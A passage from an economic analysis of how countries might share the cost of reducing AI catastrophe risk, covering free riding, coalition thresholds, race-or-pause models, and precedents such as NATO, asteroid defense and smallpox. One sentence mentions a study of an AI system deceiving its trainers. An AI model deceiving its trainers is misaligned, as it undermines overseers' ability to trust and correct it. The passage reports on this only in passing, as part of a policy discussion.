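| United States | 3.5 million | 72% | 14.4% | 503,000 | $7.1 trillion |
| China | 14.1 million | 10% | 2% | 283,000 | $620 billion |
| India | 14.8 million | 0.2% | 0.04% | 5,900 | $2.7 billion |

India has more than four times as many lives at stake as the United States, but by regulating its own developers it would save only about 1 percent as many of its people as the United States would by doing the same. The Indian figure leaves out private data centers. If counting them made India's capacity ten times as large, India would save 59,000 of its people, less than an eighth of the American number. To match the American number, India would have to remove 3.4 percent of the world's risk.

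Even if India could remove the whole risk by itself, the benefit to Indians would be worth about $6.6 trillion at their own VSL, less than Americans would gain from removing 14.4 percent of the risk.

Computing capacity is a poor measure of danger, and the choice of measure matters a lot for China. If risk were instead proportional to the number of notable models, 53 percent of it would arise in the United States and 32 percent in China. Domestic regulation would then save 367,000 Americans and 892,000 Chinese. China would therefore save more of its own people than the United States would, but it would save fewer if risk were proportional to computing capacity. India comes far behind on both measures.

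The American government also has some control over AI development abroad, because it restricts exports of the advanced chips that developers everywhere need. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The United States can therefore slow Chinese developers down, but smuggling weakens its control. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing capacity. Having fewer chips also does not necessarily make a developer more careful.

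India's influence on foreign developers is mostly diplomatic and commercial. In February 2026 it hosted a summit where thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments. Singh and colleagues describe two of them, which were to publish data on how people use AI and to test models better in underrepresented languages. The summit's declaration, which 92 countries endorsed, does not use the word "safety". India can evidently get frontier developers' attention, but it has used it mainly for purposes other than safety.

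One of the summit's working groups also proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of material on testing, evaluating and deploying AI systems. India could help build it without having any frontier developers of its own, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe would depend on whether developers in other countries used it.

### A method that nobody uses

A lighthouse helps any captain who looks at it, but a method for controlling AI systems protects nobody until developers apply it. In the terms used above,

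c = e × a,

where e is the fraction of the risk that the method would remove if every developer used it, and a is the part of the risk that comes from developers who do use it. If nobody adopts the method, a is zero, and so is the benefit, however good the research was.

This changes the earlier calculation for a $10 billion program whose methods would cut the risk by 0.01 pp if everyone used them. With universal adoption, the American benefit-cost ratio is 6.9 on the cautious inputs, so the United States breaks even if the developers who adopt the methods account for about 15 percent of the risk. American developers alone probably account for more than that, so the United States could justify the program even if no foreign company used the results.

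China has a ratio of 4.4, so to break even it needs the methods to be adopted by developers who account for 23 percent of the risk. Its own developers account for 10 percent if risk is proportional to computing capacity and 32 percent if it is proportional to the number of models, so adoption at home might not be enough. India doesn't break even on the cautious inputs, even if every developer adopts the methods. On the less cautious inputs, it needs adoption by developers who account for 37 percent of the risk, nearly all of them abroad.

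Many researchers doubt that better methods spread by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, warns that developing better tools for managing risk does little to get developers to adopt good practices, and that some kinds of accident may continue even though established methods could prevent them. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that finding more good practices is not the bottleneck. It notes that some people had expected development to halt once there was evidence of an AI system deceiving its trainers, but when Anthropic published a study of such behavior, experts were debating within days whether it counted as evidence.

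Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one encouraging example. People compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Nearly all the major developers use it. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* says this imperfect alignment technique spread because developers needed it to compete, whether or not they cared about alignment. The speaker in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* said that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model", so researchers should aim for techniques good enough that every developer wants them.

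RLHF made models more useful to customers, so developers had a commercial reason to adopt it. Many other safety methods, such as tests that delay a release or safeguards that slow a system down, don't give them that reason. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading American developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous, which suggests that they avoid precautions that would put them behind competitors.

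A government can require its own developers to use a costly method. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might supply safety to everyone by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. Cost matters more for developers abroad, whom a government may be unable to compel. A government that funds safety research therefore has a selfish reason to spend some of the money on making the results cheap and easy to use, even for a rival's developers, because its own citizens are safer if those developers adopt them.

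## What changes when several large powers could pay

On the cautious inputs, a $10 billion program that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would be worth about $69 billion to Americans and $44 billion to people in China. Either government would gain by paying for all of it. But each would save $10 billion if the other paid instead, so both have a reason to wait.

### Each may wait for the other

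Suppose the two governments must decide at the same time whether to pay, without consulting each other. If both pay, they fund the same research twice and the duplicate adds nothing. The table gives each country's net gain in billions of dollars, with the American gain first.

| | China pays | China waits |
|---|---|---|
| United States pays | 59, 34 | 59, 44 |
| United States waits | 69, 34 | 0, 0 |

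An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither government would want to change on its own. The game between the United States and China has two equilibria, and in each, one government pays for the program while the other waits. The world gets the program either way, but each government prefers the equilibrium in which the other pays, and nothing in the game determines which they will reach.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each government pays with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between paying and waiting. If China pays with probability q, the United States gains 59 by paying and 69 × q by waiting. These are equal when q is 59 ÷ 69, so China waits 14.5 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, the United States waits 22.7 percent of the time. The chance that both wait is 0.145 × 0.227, or 3.3 percent. The probabilities can represent each government's doubt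 about what the other will do, even though governments don't decide by lottery.

In the mixed equilibrium, the chance that neither country pays is the cost squared divided by the product of the two national benefits, so it rises quickly with the cost. If the same program cost $40 billion, either country would still gain by paying alone, but there would be a 53 percent chance that neither paid.

A second chance to pay can make things worse. Suppose the governments can reconsider every year, and each year of delay reduces both the cost and the benefit of the $10 billion program by a tenth. Waiting is now less dangerous, so both governments wait more often. In the mixed equilibrium, there is a 47 percent chance that neither government pays in the first year, and the program starts about eleven months late on average.

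The two governments should be able to solve most of this by talking, because $10 billion is small compared with what both countries gain. But a government that convinces the other it will never pay gets the program for free, so each has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

### Who pays when contributions add up

Even when governments can each pay for part of a research program, the one that wants the most research ends up paying for all of it. Olson called this a tendency for "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones and meant only that a group's members bear costs out of proportion to their benefits.

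Either China or the United States is the great member, depending on how one values lives. The table uses the earlier example with logarithmic returns.

| Value of a Chinese statistical life | United States alone would spend | China alone would spend | Who pays if both can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the American value | $32 billion | $162 billion | China |
| Scaled by income, elasticity 0.55 | $32 billion | $52 billion | China |
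| Scaled by income, elasticity 1 | $32 billion | $17 billion | United States |

Governments decide how much to spend on safety by what it is worth to their own people. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is proportional to income, the United States has more at stake in money than China, although China has four times as many lives at stake. The United States then spends $32 billion and China spends nothing, because another dollar would return only about 63 cents to Chinese citizens. If the income elasticity of VSL were below about 0.75, China would pay instead.

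With an elasticity of 1, the American people pay $32 billion for the program and have a net gain of $28 billion. The Chinese people value the program less but have a larger net gain, $38 billion, because they pay nothing.

Olson doubted that the largest member could bargain the others into contributing. It can threaten to spend less unless they do, but it would suffer more than they would if it carried out the threat, so they needn't believe it. His argument seems right for a country like the United Kingdom, which in this example would spend nothing even if the United States stopped spending.

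The threat is more serious between the United States and China. If the United States withdrew for good, China would spend $17 billion, and Americans would gain $41 billion at no cost, compared with the $28 billion they gain by paying. But the world's total benefit would fall from $1,435 billion to about $980 billion. The United States would also have difficulty making its withdrawal permanent. Once China had spent its $17 billion, Americans would gain by adding another $15 billion, and if China expected that, it would wait.

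*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) works out a similar case in which two equal blocs each decide how many of their members should cooperate. When each bloc responded to the other, half the members cooperated and the average payoff was 2.5, compared with 3 if everyone had cooperated. A bloc that could predict the other's response did better by having fewer of its members cooperate. The other bloc then had more of its members cooperate, but not enough to make up the difference.

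Olson noted that the burden tends to spread because paying makes the largest member poorer, so it values its remaining money more, while free riders are richer and may want more of the good. This effect could matter for a program costing several percent of GDP, but it hardly matters at $32 billion, about 0.01 percent of what the United States produces in a decade.

### When one country's spending replaces another's

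Crowding out happens when one contributor's spending leads another to spend less. In the same example, the United States wants total spending of $32 billion. If China contributes $10 billion, the United States contributes $22 billion, and the total is still $32 billion. A British contribution of $1 billion would likewise save American taxpayers $1 billion without reducing the risk.

Crowding out is complete only if the American government adjusts its budget to reach a total it has worked out in advance, and if foreign research is a perfect substitute for American research. A government that has never decided how much safety it wants is unlikely to cut its own program because a foreign one has grown. If Britain pays for work that the United States would not have funded, the United States has no spending on that work to cut.

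Different measures can still partly replace each other. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a detection network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either one alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only 0.25 percentage points.

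If China paid for safer laboratories, the detection network would therefore be worth half as much to Americans. A national benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and the United States would drop the network. The same could happen if one country funded better methods for training AI systems and another had planned to fund better monitoring of them.

### Groups that gain even if everyone else free rides

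Many programs are too expensive for any one country. Schelling considered a group whose members all have the same stake, and defined k as the smallest number who would be better off cooperating than if nobody cooperated, even though the rest contribute nothing. The political scientist Russell Hardin took up the idea in a 1982 book on collective action. A k-group is a set of members who gain from providing a public good even though others free ride, so Olson's single payer is a k-group of one.

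Countries have unequal stakes, so it matters which ones join. A group of countries gains if the global benefit-cost ratio exceeds 1 divided by the group's combined share of the benefit. The table starts with the United States and adds China, India and the European Union one at a time. The money columns use an income elasticity of 1 and a European Union share of about 18 percent of world output.

| | Combined share, lives | Ratio needed | Combined share, money | Ratio needed |
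|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 24 | 26% | 3.8 |
| + China | 21.2% | 4.7 | 43% | 2.3 |
| + India | 39.0% | 2.6 | 47% | 2.1 |
| + European Union | 44.4% | 2.3 | 65% | 1.5 |

As before, each pair of columns uses its own measure of the global benefit. India adds more than any other partner when the benefit is measured in lives, but little when it is measured in money. A government seeking a partner to share the cost should approach the European Union first.

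Shulman and Thornley's $1 trillion project, which cuts the risk by 0.1 pp, is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious inputs, but countries in a coalition could gain by splitting the cost. The next table shows the calculation with 2026 populations, which raise the American benefit to $690 billion. It scales the European and Indian values of a statistical life by income and divides the cost in proportion to the benefits.

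| | National benefit | Share of the $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $690 billion | $408 billion |
| European Union | $470 billion | $278 billion |
| China | $440 billion | $260 billion |
| India | $92 billion | $54 billion |
| Total | $1,692 billion | $1,000 billion |

Every member gets back about $1.69 for each dollar it pays, but not all four have to take part. The United States and China together gain $1,130 billion, so those two are a k-group by themselves, as are the United States and the European Union.

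The smaller coalition is less profitable for its members but may be more stable. With four members, China can leave and expect the other three to continue, because they still gain $1,252 billion. With only the United States and China, the project ends if either leaves, so neither can free ride on the other.

When every power is needed, each can hold out for better terms, as Olson warned. China would gain by joining if it paid less than $440 billion, and the United States if it paid less than $690 billion. China's payment could therefore be anywhere between $310 billion and $440 billion, and the two countries might fail to agree on the figure.

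### Acting alone and acting together

Besley and Dixit (2018), in *Environmental catastrophes and mitigation policies in a multiregion world*, estimated the value of cooperation on another global risk. Their model divides the world into China, the United States, Europe and everyone else. Greenhouse gases from any region raise the yearly chance of a climate catastrophe in every region. Besley and Dixit set the cost of a catastrophe at two years' output, slightly more than their estimate of what Hurricane Katrina cost New Orleans relative to the city's economy. They then asked how much a region would pay to slow emissions growth from 3 percent a year to 2.1 percent.

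| Who slows emissions | Value to the United States, percent of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Every region | 3.3 |
| Every region except the United States | 2.7 |
| United States joins when all others already act | 0.6 more |
| United States alone | 0.4 |

A free rider keeps about 80 percent of the benefit. If slowing emissions cost each region 1 percent of its GDP, all of them would be much better off acting together, but none would gain enough from its own contribution to join voluntarily.

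These figures are a poor guide to funding AI research, because one country can fund a whole research program but can't reduce another country's emissions. They are a better guide to careful deployment, where each government controls mainly its own developers.

In this model, one region's efforts make another's more valuable, which is the opposite of crowding out. American emissions cuts are worth 0.6 percent of GDP when others also act and 0.4 percent when they don't. Besley and Dixit say this result depends on their numbers and is not general. They assume an S-shaped relation between greenhouse gases and the chance of catastrophe, and at the world's current position on that curve, a cut does more good if others are cutting too.

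When AI risks are high, making a second developer safe can reduce the total risk by more than making the first one safe. Suppose two developers each have an independent 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 75 percent. Making one of them safe reduces the total by 25 percentage points, and making the other safe as well removes the remaining 50. If each developer's risk is 1 percent, the two reductions are almost equal.

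Besley and Dixit also considered unequal losses, with a catastrophe that would cost the United States and Europe one year's output and everyone else three. Joint action would then be worth about 1.7 percent of GDP in the United States and Europe and 5 percent elsewhere. Governments that disagree about the danger from AI would also value joint action differently, so an agreement that required each to pay the same fraction of GDP could lose the support of those that worry least.

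### Does the world need one dominant state?

In the 1970s, some scholars of international relations concluded that an open world economy needed a dominant state, or hegemon. Trade had been unusually open when Britain was dominant in the nineteenth century and when the United States was dominant in the mid-twentieth. Hegemonic stability theory explained this by treating states as what Olson called a privileged group, in which the hegemon gained enough from an open world economy to maintain it.

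Snidal (1985) objected in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* that the theory assumes states can't act collectively. If they can, a hegemon's decline may lead to a better and more fairly distributed outcome than when the hegemon was strongest.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose returns are again logarithmic, and state A receives 20 percent of the world's benefit while B and C receive 5 percent each. A spends $190 billion, and B and C free ride. If all three shared the cost of a larger program in proportion to their benefits, B's net gain would fall from $150 billion to $122 billion, so B would refuse.

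Suppose A declines and the others grow until each has 10 percent. None of them wants total spending above $90 billion when acting alone, so without an agreement the total falls by more than half. With an agreement it rises to $290 billion. Each gains a net $243 billion, more than the $230 billion it would gain if there were no agreement and the other two paid for everything. B now has a reason to negotiate, because it can no longer rely on A.

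The example also shows the weak point in Snidal's argument. Equal powers do better than a hegemon only if they can sustain their agreement, but B gains about $300 billion by staying out if A and C would go ahead as a pair.

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accepted Snidal's conclusion but called his defense of it ill-founded and offered another model to support it. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, discusses three challenges to the theory, one of which questions whether free trade is a public good. That challenge doesn't apply to AI catastrophe risk, because a country that lowers the risk can't exclude others from the benefit the way it can exclude them from its markets. Snidal's criticism does apply, because the United States and China can negotiate.

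### When the contribution is restraint

Schelling compared two problems that a group of whalers might face. If they want a lighthouse, some number k of them can pay for it and ignore the free riders, who do no harm. But free riders can defeat an effort to preserve the whales. Once enough ships hunt without limit, restraint isn't worthwhile for the other whalers, however many of them there are. Their restraint also leaves more whales for the ships that don't hold back.

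Safety research is like a lighthouse, in that one country can pay for it and others benefit. Deciding not to build dangerous AI is more like observing a limit on whaling, which depends on restraint by each country able to break it. A country's share of the benefit is a poor guide to whether it will show that restraint, because it must also consider what a rival could do with a lead.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this choice for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Two states each decide whether to race or pause. Four variables determine the result:

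- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead. It is zero when they are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The damage from an uncontrolled system, D, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. (The paper writes this as C, which here already means the cost of a program.)
- The uncertainty, σ, makes the winner harder to predict.

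If the winning state is racing, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both states, but there is none if the winner has paused. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning, from 50 to 82 percent when the two are level and σ is 0.1.

Suppose W is 1 and D is 5, so a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. The table gives a state's expected payoff.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
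|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| State races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and otherwise races, because a single pause does little to reduce the risk. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If only one pauses, the other will probably win anyway, so the chance falls only to 12.3 percent. If both pause, it falls to zero.

### When a state pauses even if its rival races

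Let r be the 15 percent risk, p the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B = r ÷ σ the advantage from racing. A state pauses if its rival pauses when

D > (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1,

and it pauses even if its rival races when

D > ((1 − r) × W ÷ r) × (e^B − 1) × p − 1.

For two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

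| World | Stable outcome | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Level states, D below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Level states, D from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Level states, D above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | One state is ahead and D is moderate |

A lead changes the thresholds a good deal. With a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both powers made the same choice. Once D exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until D reaches 3.6. Above that, the only stable outcome is that both pause. For level rivals, that would require a D of 8.9.

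A smaller prize also helps by lowering the thresholds for level states, which fall to 0.8 and 5.9 if W is 0.7 instead of 1. If σ is 0.2, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) gives a rough guess at D, although VSL suits small risks and this one is large. At the current American VSL, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $5,000 trillion. D is then above 8.9 unless the United States values beating China at more than about $560 trillion, or 18 years of American output. At an elasticity of 1, the threshold for China is also about 18 years of its own output. On these numbers, a government that cared only about its citizens' lives and incomes would probably pause even while its rival raced.

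That result depends heavily on the 15 percent, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. The median estimate for extinction in these surveys was often around 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. An older group put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. No calculation connects these figures to the 15 percent. The surveys also asked about AI in general, whereas the figure used in the model should be the extra risk that a state creates by racing.

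The formulas also use the 15 percent risk to set the advantage from racing. Lowering the risk to 5 percent therefore shrinks the advantage too, and the threshold for pausing against a racing rival falls from 8.9 to 5.2. A safer race would then make a state more willing to drop out, which is hard to believe. If the risk falls to 5 percent but the advantage stays the same, the thresholds rise to 6.8 and 32. The United States would then keep racing against a racing rival if it valued victory at more than about five years of output.

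In the model, one of the two states always builds superintelligence, even if both have paused, and a paused state that wins builds it with no risk. "Pause" is therefore closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but the formulas include no outcome in which nobody succeeds.

They acknowledge that their model also simplifies by letting states choose only once, ending the race with the first superintelligence, and assuming that leaders pursue the national interest, which those facing elections may not do. They expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain. Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is a reason to check their inputs, though not to reject their algebra.

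Governments' actions depend on how large they believe D is. Roussel and colleagues argue that these estimates are rising, and cite the 2023 declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, an American executive order on AI safety from the same year, and the national safety institutes that followed. The trend is less clear than they suggest, since President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

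Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Not signing such a mild agreement doesn't show that the American or Chinese government would refuse a binding pause that also bound its rival.

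## What experiments and past global problems show

Olson's rule gives the conditions under which a country gains by paying for everyone, but not whether its government will then pay. The evidence on that comes from economists' experiments with small groups of people playing for money, and from several global problems in which one country had a large enough stake to act alone.

### When one player profits from paying alone

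Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, recreated Olson's privileged group in an Amsterdam laboratory. Their 81 participants played in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. In a normal group, each token in the pool gave half a token to each of the three players, so contributors lost tokens although the group gained. In a privileged group, one player received 1.5 tokens for every token in the pool, while the other two still received half. The favored player therefore profited from every token they contributed, whatever the others did.

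The favored player had a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, the United States has a ratio of 1.6 for the $400 billion package.

In some groups, players could also punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and took three from the person punished. The table gives average contributions per round.

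| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Favored player (out of 20) | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| Each other player in a privileged group (out of 20) | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Each player in a normal group (out of 20) | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| Whole privileged group (out of 60) | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| Whole normal group (out of 60) | 12.6 | 47.2 |

Without punishment, Olson's prediction was fairly accurate. The favored players contributed 85 percent of their tokens, and privileged groups raised twice as much as normal ones. The other players gave about as much as people in normal groups, so the favored players' contributions did not crowd theirs out.

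The favored players held some tokens back, although contributing everything earned them the most. Reuben and Riedl found that they gave less after rounds in which the others had given little, apparently to retaliate. In the last round, when retaliation could no longer influence anyone, the average group total was 20.4 tokens, about what a group contributes when the favored player gives everything and the others give nothing. A government that resents free riders might likewise hold back from a program that would pay for itself.

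Punishment nearly quadrupled contributions in normal groups but raised them by less than half in privileged ones. The difference between the group totals (47.2 and 37.1) could be due to chance, but the difference between ordinary players' contributions (15.7 and 9.3) probably isn't.

The payoffs may explain this. If the favored player gives 20 tokens and the others give none, all three end the round with 30. If everyone gives 20, the favored player ends with 90 and the others still have 30. The ordinary players gain nothing from full cooperation, so they have little reason to accept punishment as fair. In a normal group, full cooperation raises everyone's earnings from 20 to 30.

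The favored players also punished poorly, since how much they punished someone had little to do with how much that person had contributed. They did punish far less when everyone had contributed everything. Early in the game, ordinary players seemed to punish favored players just for being favored. People who were punished after contributing nothing raised their next contribution about twice as much in normal groups as in privileged ones.

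So the experiment supports the claim that a member with a large stake will contribute, but it gives little reason to expect that this member can pressure the others into contributing.

People may cooperate more when the group member with the strongest incentive to contribute makes a sacrifice by doing so. *Leading with(out) Sacrifice* (Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2009) compared teams in which one member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the rest. The other members cooperated more when contributing was still a sacrifice for that member than when it always left that member better off. *Leading by Words in Privileged Groups* (Weisser, 2011) similarly reports that people may contribute less when other members gain more from the public good.

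A later experiment is consistent with this. In *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements* (Otten, Buskens and colleagues, 2020), 192 people played in groups of three, in a game that allowed punishment. One member of each group received 0.75 tokens for each token in the pool and the others received 0.5, so nobody profited from contributing alone. The member with the higher return gave 15.7 of 20 tokens on average and the others gave 12.9, compared with 9.3 in the privileged groups in Amsterdam. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

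Otten and colleagues also asked participants what each member ought to give. About a fifth thought everyone should give everything. Another fifth wanted the member with the higher return to give everything and the others half, which would equalize earnings, and a further fifth wanted something in between. Groups whose members disagreed contributed about as much as groups whose members agreed. This is mildly encouraging for countries that can't agree on a fair division of costs, although the participants never learned each other's views and so couldn't argue about them.

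It also matters why one member is stronger. *Heterogeneity and cooperation* (Kölle, 2015) found that unequal ability to provide the good raised and stabilized contributions. An earlier version, *Heterogeneity and Cooperation in Privileged Groups* (2012), reports that unequal valuation of the good had negative effects. The United States has both an unusually large stake, measured in money, and most of the world's AI computing capacity, so other governments could see it either as the main beneficiary or as the country best able to help.

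None of these experiments reproduces the position of the United States and China, which could each pay for everything but might each wait for the other to do so. The players also knew exactly what a token would return, whereas government officials funding AI safety spend other people's money and do not know even roughly what it will return.

### How NATO's members shared the cost of defense

In the summer of 1965, the RAND Corporation asked Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser for an argument that would persuade America's allies to spend more on NATO. Zeckhauser (2015) recalls in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that they greatly disappointed their superiors by concluding that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect.

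*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) predicts that larger members of an alliance will spend a larger fraction of their income on defense, not just more money. In NATO, deterring a Soviet attack protected every member, and a country twice as large gained roughly twice as much from each additional unit of defense.

To test this, they ranked 14 members by national income and by the percentage of it spent on defense. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.49 for 1964 and 0.635 for 1960, which used different data, and both were statistically significant. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its income on defense, Britain 7.0 percent, Germany 5.5 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Differences in income per person did not explain the pattern.

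With so few countries, though, the 1964 correlation depends heavily on which ones are included. Recalculating it without the United States gives 0.36, which is no longer significant. Leaving out Portugal instead raises it to 0.73. Portugal was poor and small but spent 7.7 percent of its income on defense, largely because it was fighting to keep its colonies. The data are good evidence that the largest member paid more than its share, and weaker evidence that size explained the differences among the rest.

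Free riding was also far from complete. In 1964 the United States had 60 percent of NATO members' combined income and did 71 percent of their defense spending. In the simplest version of the theory, it would have done all the spending. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that smaller countries still paid because free riding made them in effect richer, as Olson had noted, and because armies have national uses, as Portugal's did. Paradoxically, they conclude, some distrust among allies can make an alliance stronger, because each member then keeps larger forces for its own purposes.

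The study's smaller test, of how NATO members paid for shared pipelines and supply depots, may be its most useful part for AI. For these, each country paid a negotiated percentage of every project's cost. In 1960 the United States accounted for 74 percent of the members' military budgets but paid only 37 percent of these shared costs. Larger countries tended to spend a smaller percentage of their income on them, with a rank correlation of −0.54. The smaller countries had an extra reason to pay, since the depots stood mostly on their soil and eventually became theirs. But the reversal fits Olson's view that members contribute more when each pays only a fraction of any additional cost. Governments could finance a joint AI safety laboratory the same way.

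The same pattern appeared elsewhere, but more weakly. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies tended to pay a higher percentage of what the organization asked of them (a correlation of 0.40). For foreign aid, the correlation between national income and the percentage given was 0.77 in one dataset and 0.44 in another, and the second was not quite statistically significant.

Later studies of NATO were less favorable to the theory. In 1980 Todd Sandler and John Forbes found that the link between a member's size and its share of the defense burden had weakened since the late 1960s. By then NATO no longer relied mainly on American nuclear retaliation and planned to fight with conventional forces too. A tank division defends the border where it is stationed, so more of its benefit goes to the country that pays for it. In 2015 Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer found widespread free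 riding among America's allies, but no evidence that smaller countries did more of it.

By 2025 Poland had overtaken the United States, spending about 4.5 percent of its output on defense compared with about 3.2 percent, according to NATO estimates. Poland borders Russia and Ukraine, and Olson and Zeckhauser had noted that a country on the enemy's border may value defense more. How threatened a government feels can therefore matter more than its country's size. For AI, this suggests that a middle-sized country whose leaders are very worried could outspend a superpower as a share of income.

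They also described a case in which no country cuts back when an ally does more. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as the United States mobilized. Governments might do the same if they came to see an AI catastrophe as an immediate danger. But the wartime Allies had already been attacked and agreed on who the enemy was, while governments today disagree about whether AI is a serious threat.

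### Asteroids

Asteroid defense is the closest example of one country paying to protect everyone. NASA-funded surveys have found most of the known near-Earth asteroids, and everyone benefits from knowing where they are. Americans make up 4.2 percent of the people protected and receive about 26 percent of the benefit measured in money, the same shares as for preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone.

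NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304.2 million for planetary defense, or about 87 cents per American. Most of it, $266.3 million, is for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids and could launch in the fall of 2027, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense*.

This spending held up while other programs faced severe cuts. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder to track dangerous asteroids* describes a hearing where members of Congress objected to a proposed 47 percent cut to NASA's science programs, which include planetary defense. But the detailed request put planetary defense slightly above its earlier level of $296.7 million, while cutting planetary science as a whole by about a third. For fiscal year 2027, a House committee recommended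 at least $283.7 million for the telescope, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The Senate had not yet acted when Villafranca (2026) described the bill in May in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*.

The benefit to Americans alone easily justifies the money. If an impact that killed everyone had a yearly chance of 1 in 700,000, it would cause about 500 expected American deaths a year. At the current American value of a statistical life, avoiding them would be worth $7.1 billion a year, so a budget of $304 million would pay for itself by removing about 4 percent of the risk. This calculation suits the earlier searches better than the new telescope, because astronomers have already found most of the asteroids large enough to end civilization, and the telescope will mainly look for smaller ones that could devastate a region.

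Other countries have not been complete free riders. In 2024 the European Space Agency launched the Hera spacecraft to inspect the asteroid that NASA had struck two years earlier. Its measurements should show how well the method would work on other asteroids, so the mission adds to the American test instead of repeating it.

A single country can pay for asteroid detection and give away the results, as it can with much AI safety research, but the two differ in most other ways. In January 2025 astronomers gave a newly discovered asteroid, 2024 YR4, a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. The estimate rose to about 3 percent before further observations ruled out the impact. No comparable observations can settle a disagreement about AI risk within a few months. Asteroid defense also has no commercial opponents. The asteroid defense budget shows that a government will pay a modest sum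 to protect the whole world from an unlikely catastrophe when scientists agree about the danger and the work threatens no industry.

### Smallpox

When the World Health Organization began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was killing about 2 million people a year. The United States had not had a case since 1949, but Americans still spent about $150 million a year on vaccination and border checks to keep the disease out.

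The World Health Organization's official history of smallpox eradication, published in 1988, puts the cost of the campaign at about $298 million. Countries where smallpox was still spreading paid roughly $200 million of this, and foreign donors paid the rest. Eradication then saved the world about $1.4 billion a year. The United States received about 11 percent of those savings, roughly twice its share of world population.

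The economist Scott Barrett, whose categories of global public goods AI Impacts applied to AI, calculated that the campaign had a global benefit-cost ratio of 159, using a discount rate of 3 percent a year. The United States needed a ratio of only 9.5 to gain from paying the whole cost itself. By the same method, its own savings were worth $5 billion, or 17 times the campaign's full cost. Even without counting lives saved, the United States would have recovered the full $298 million in about two years.

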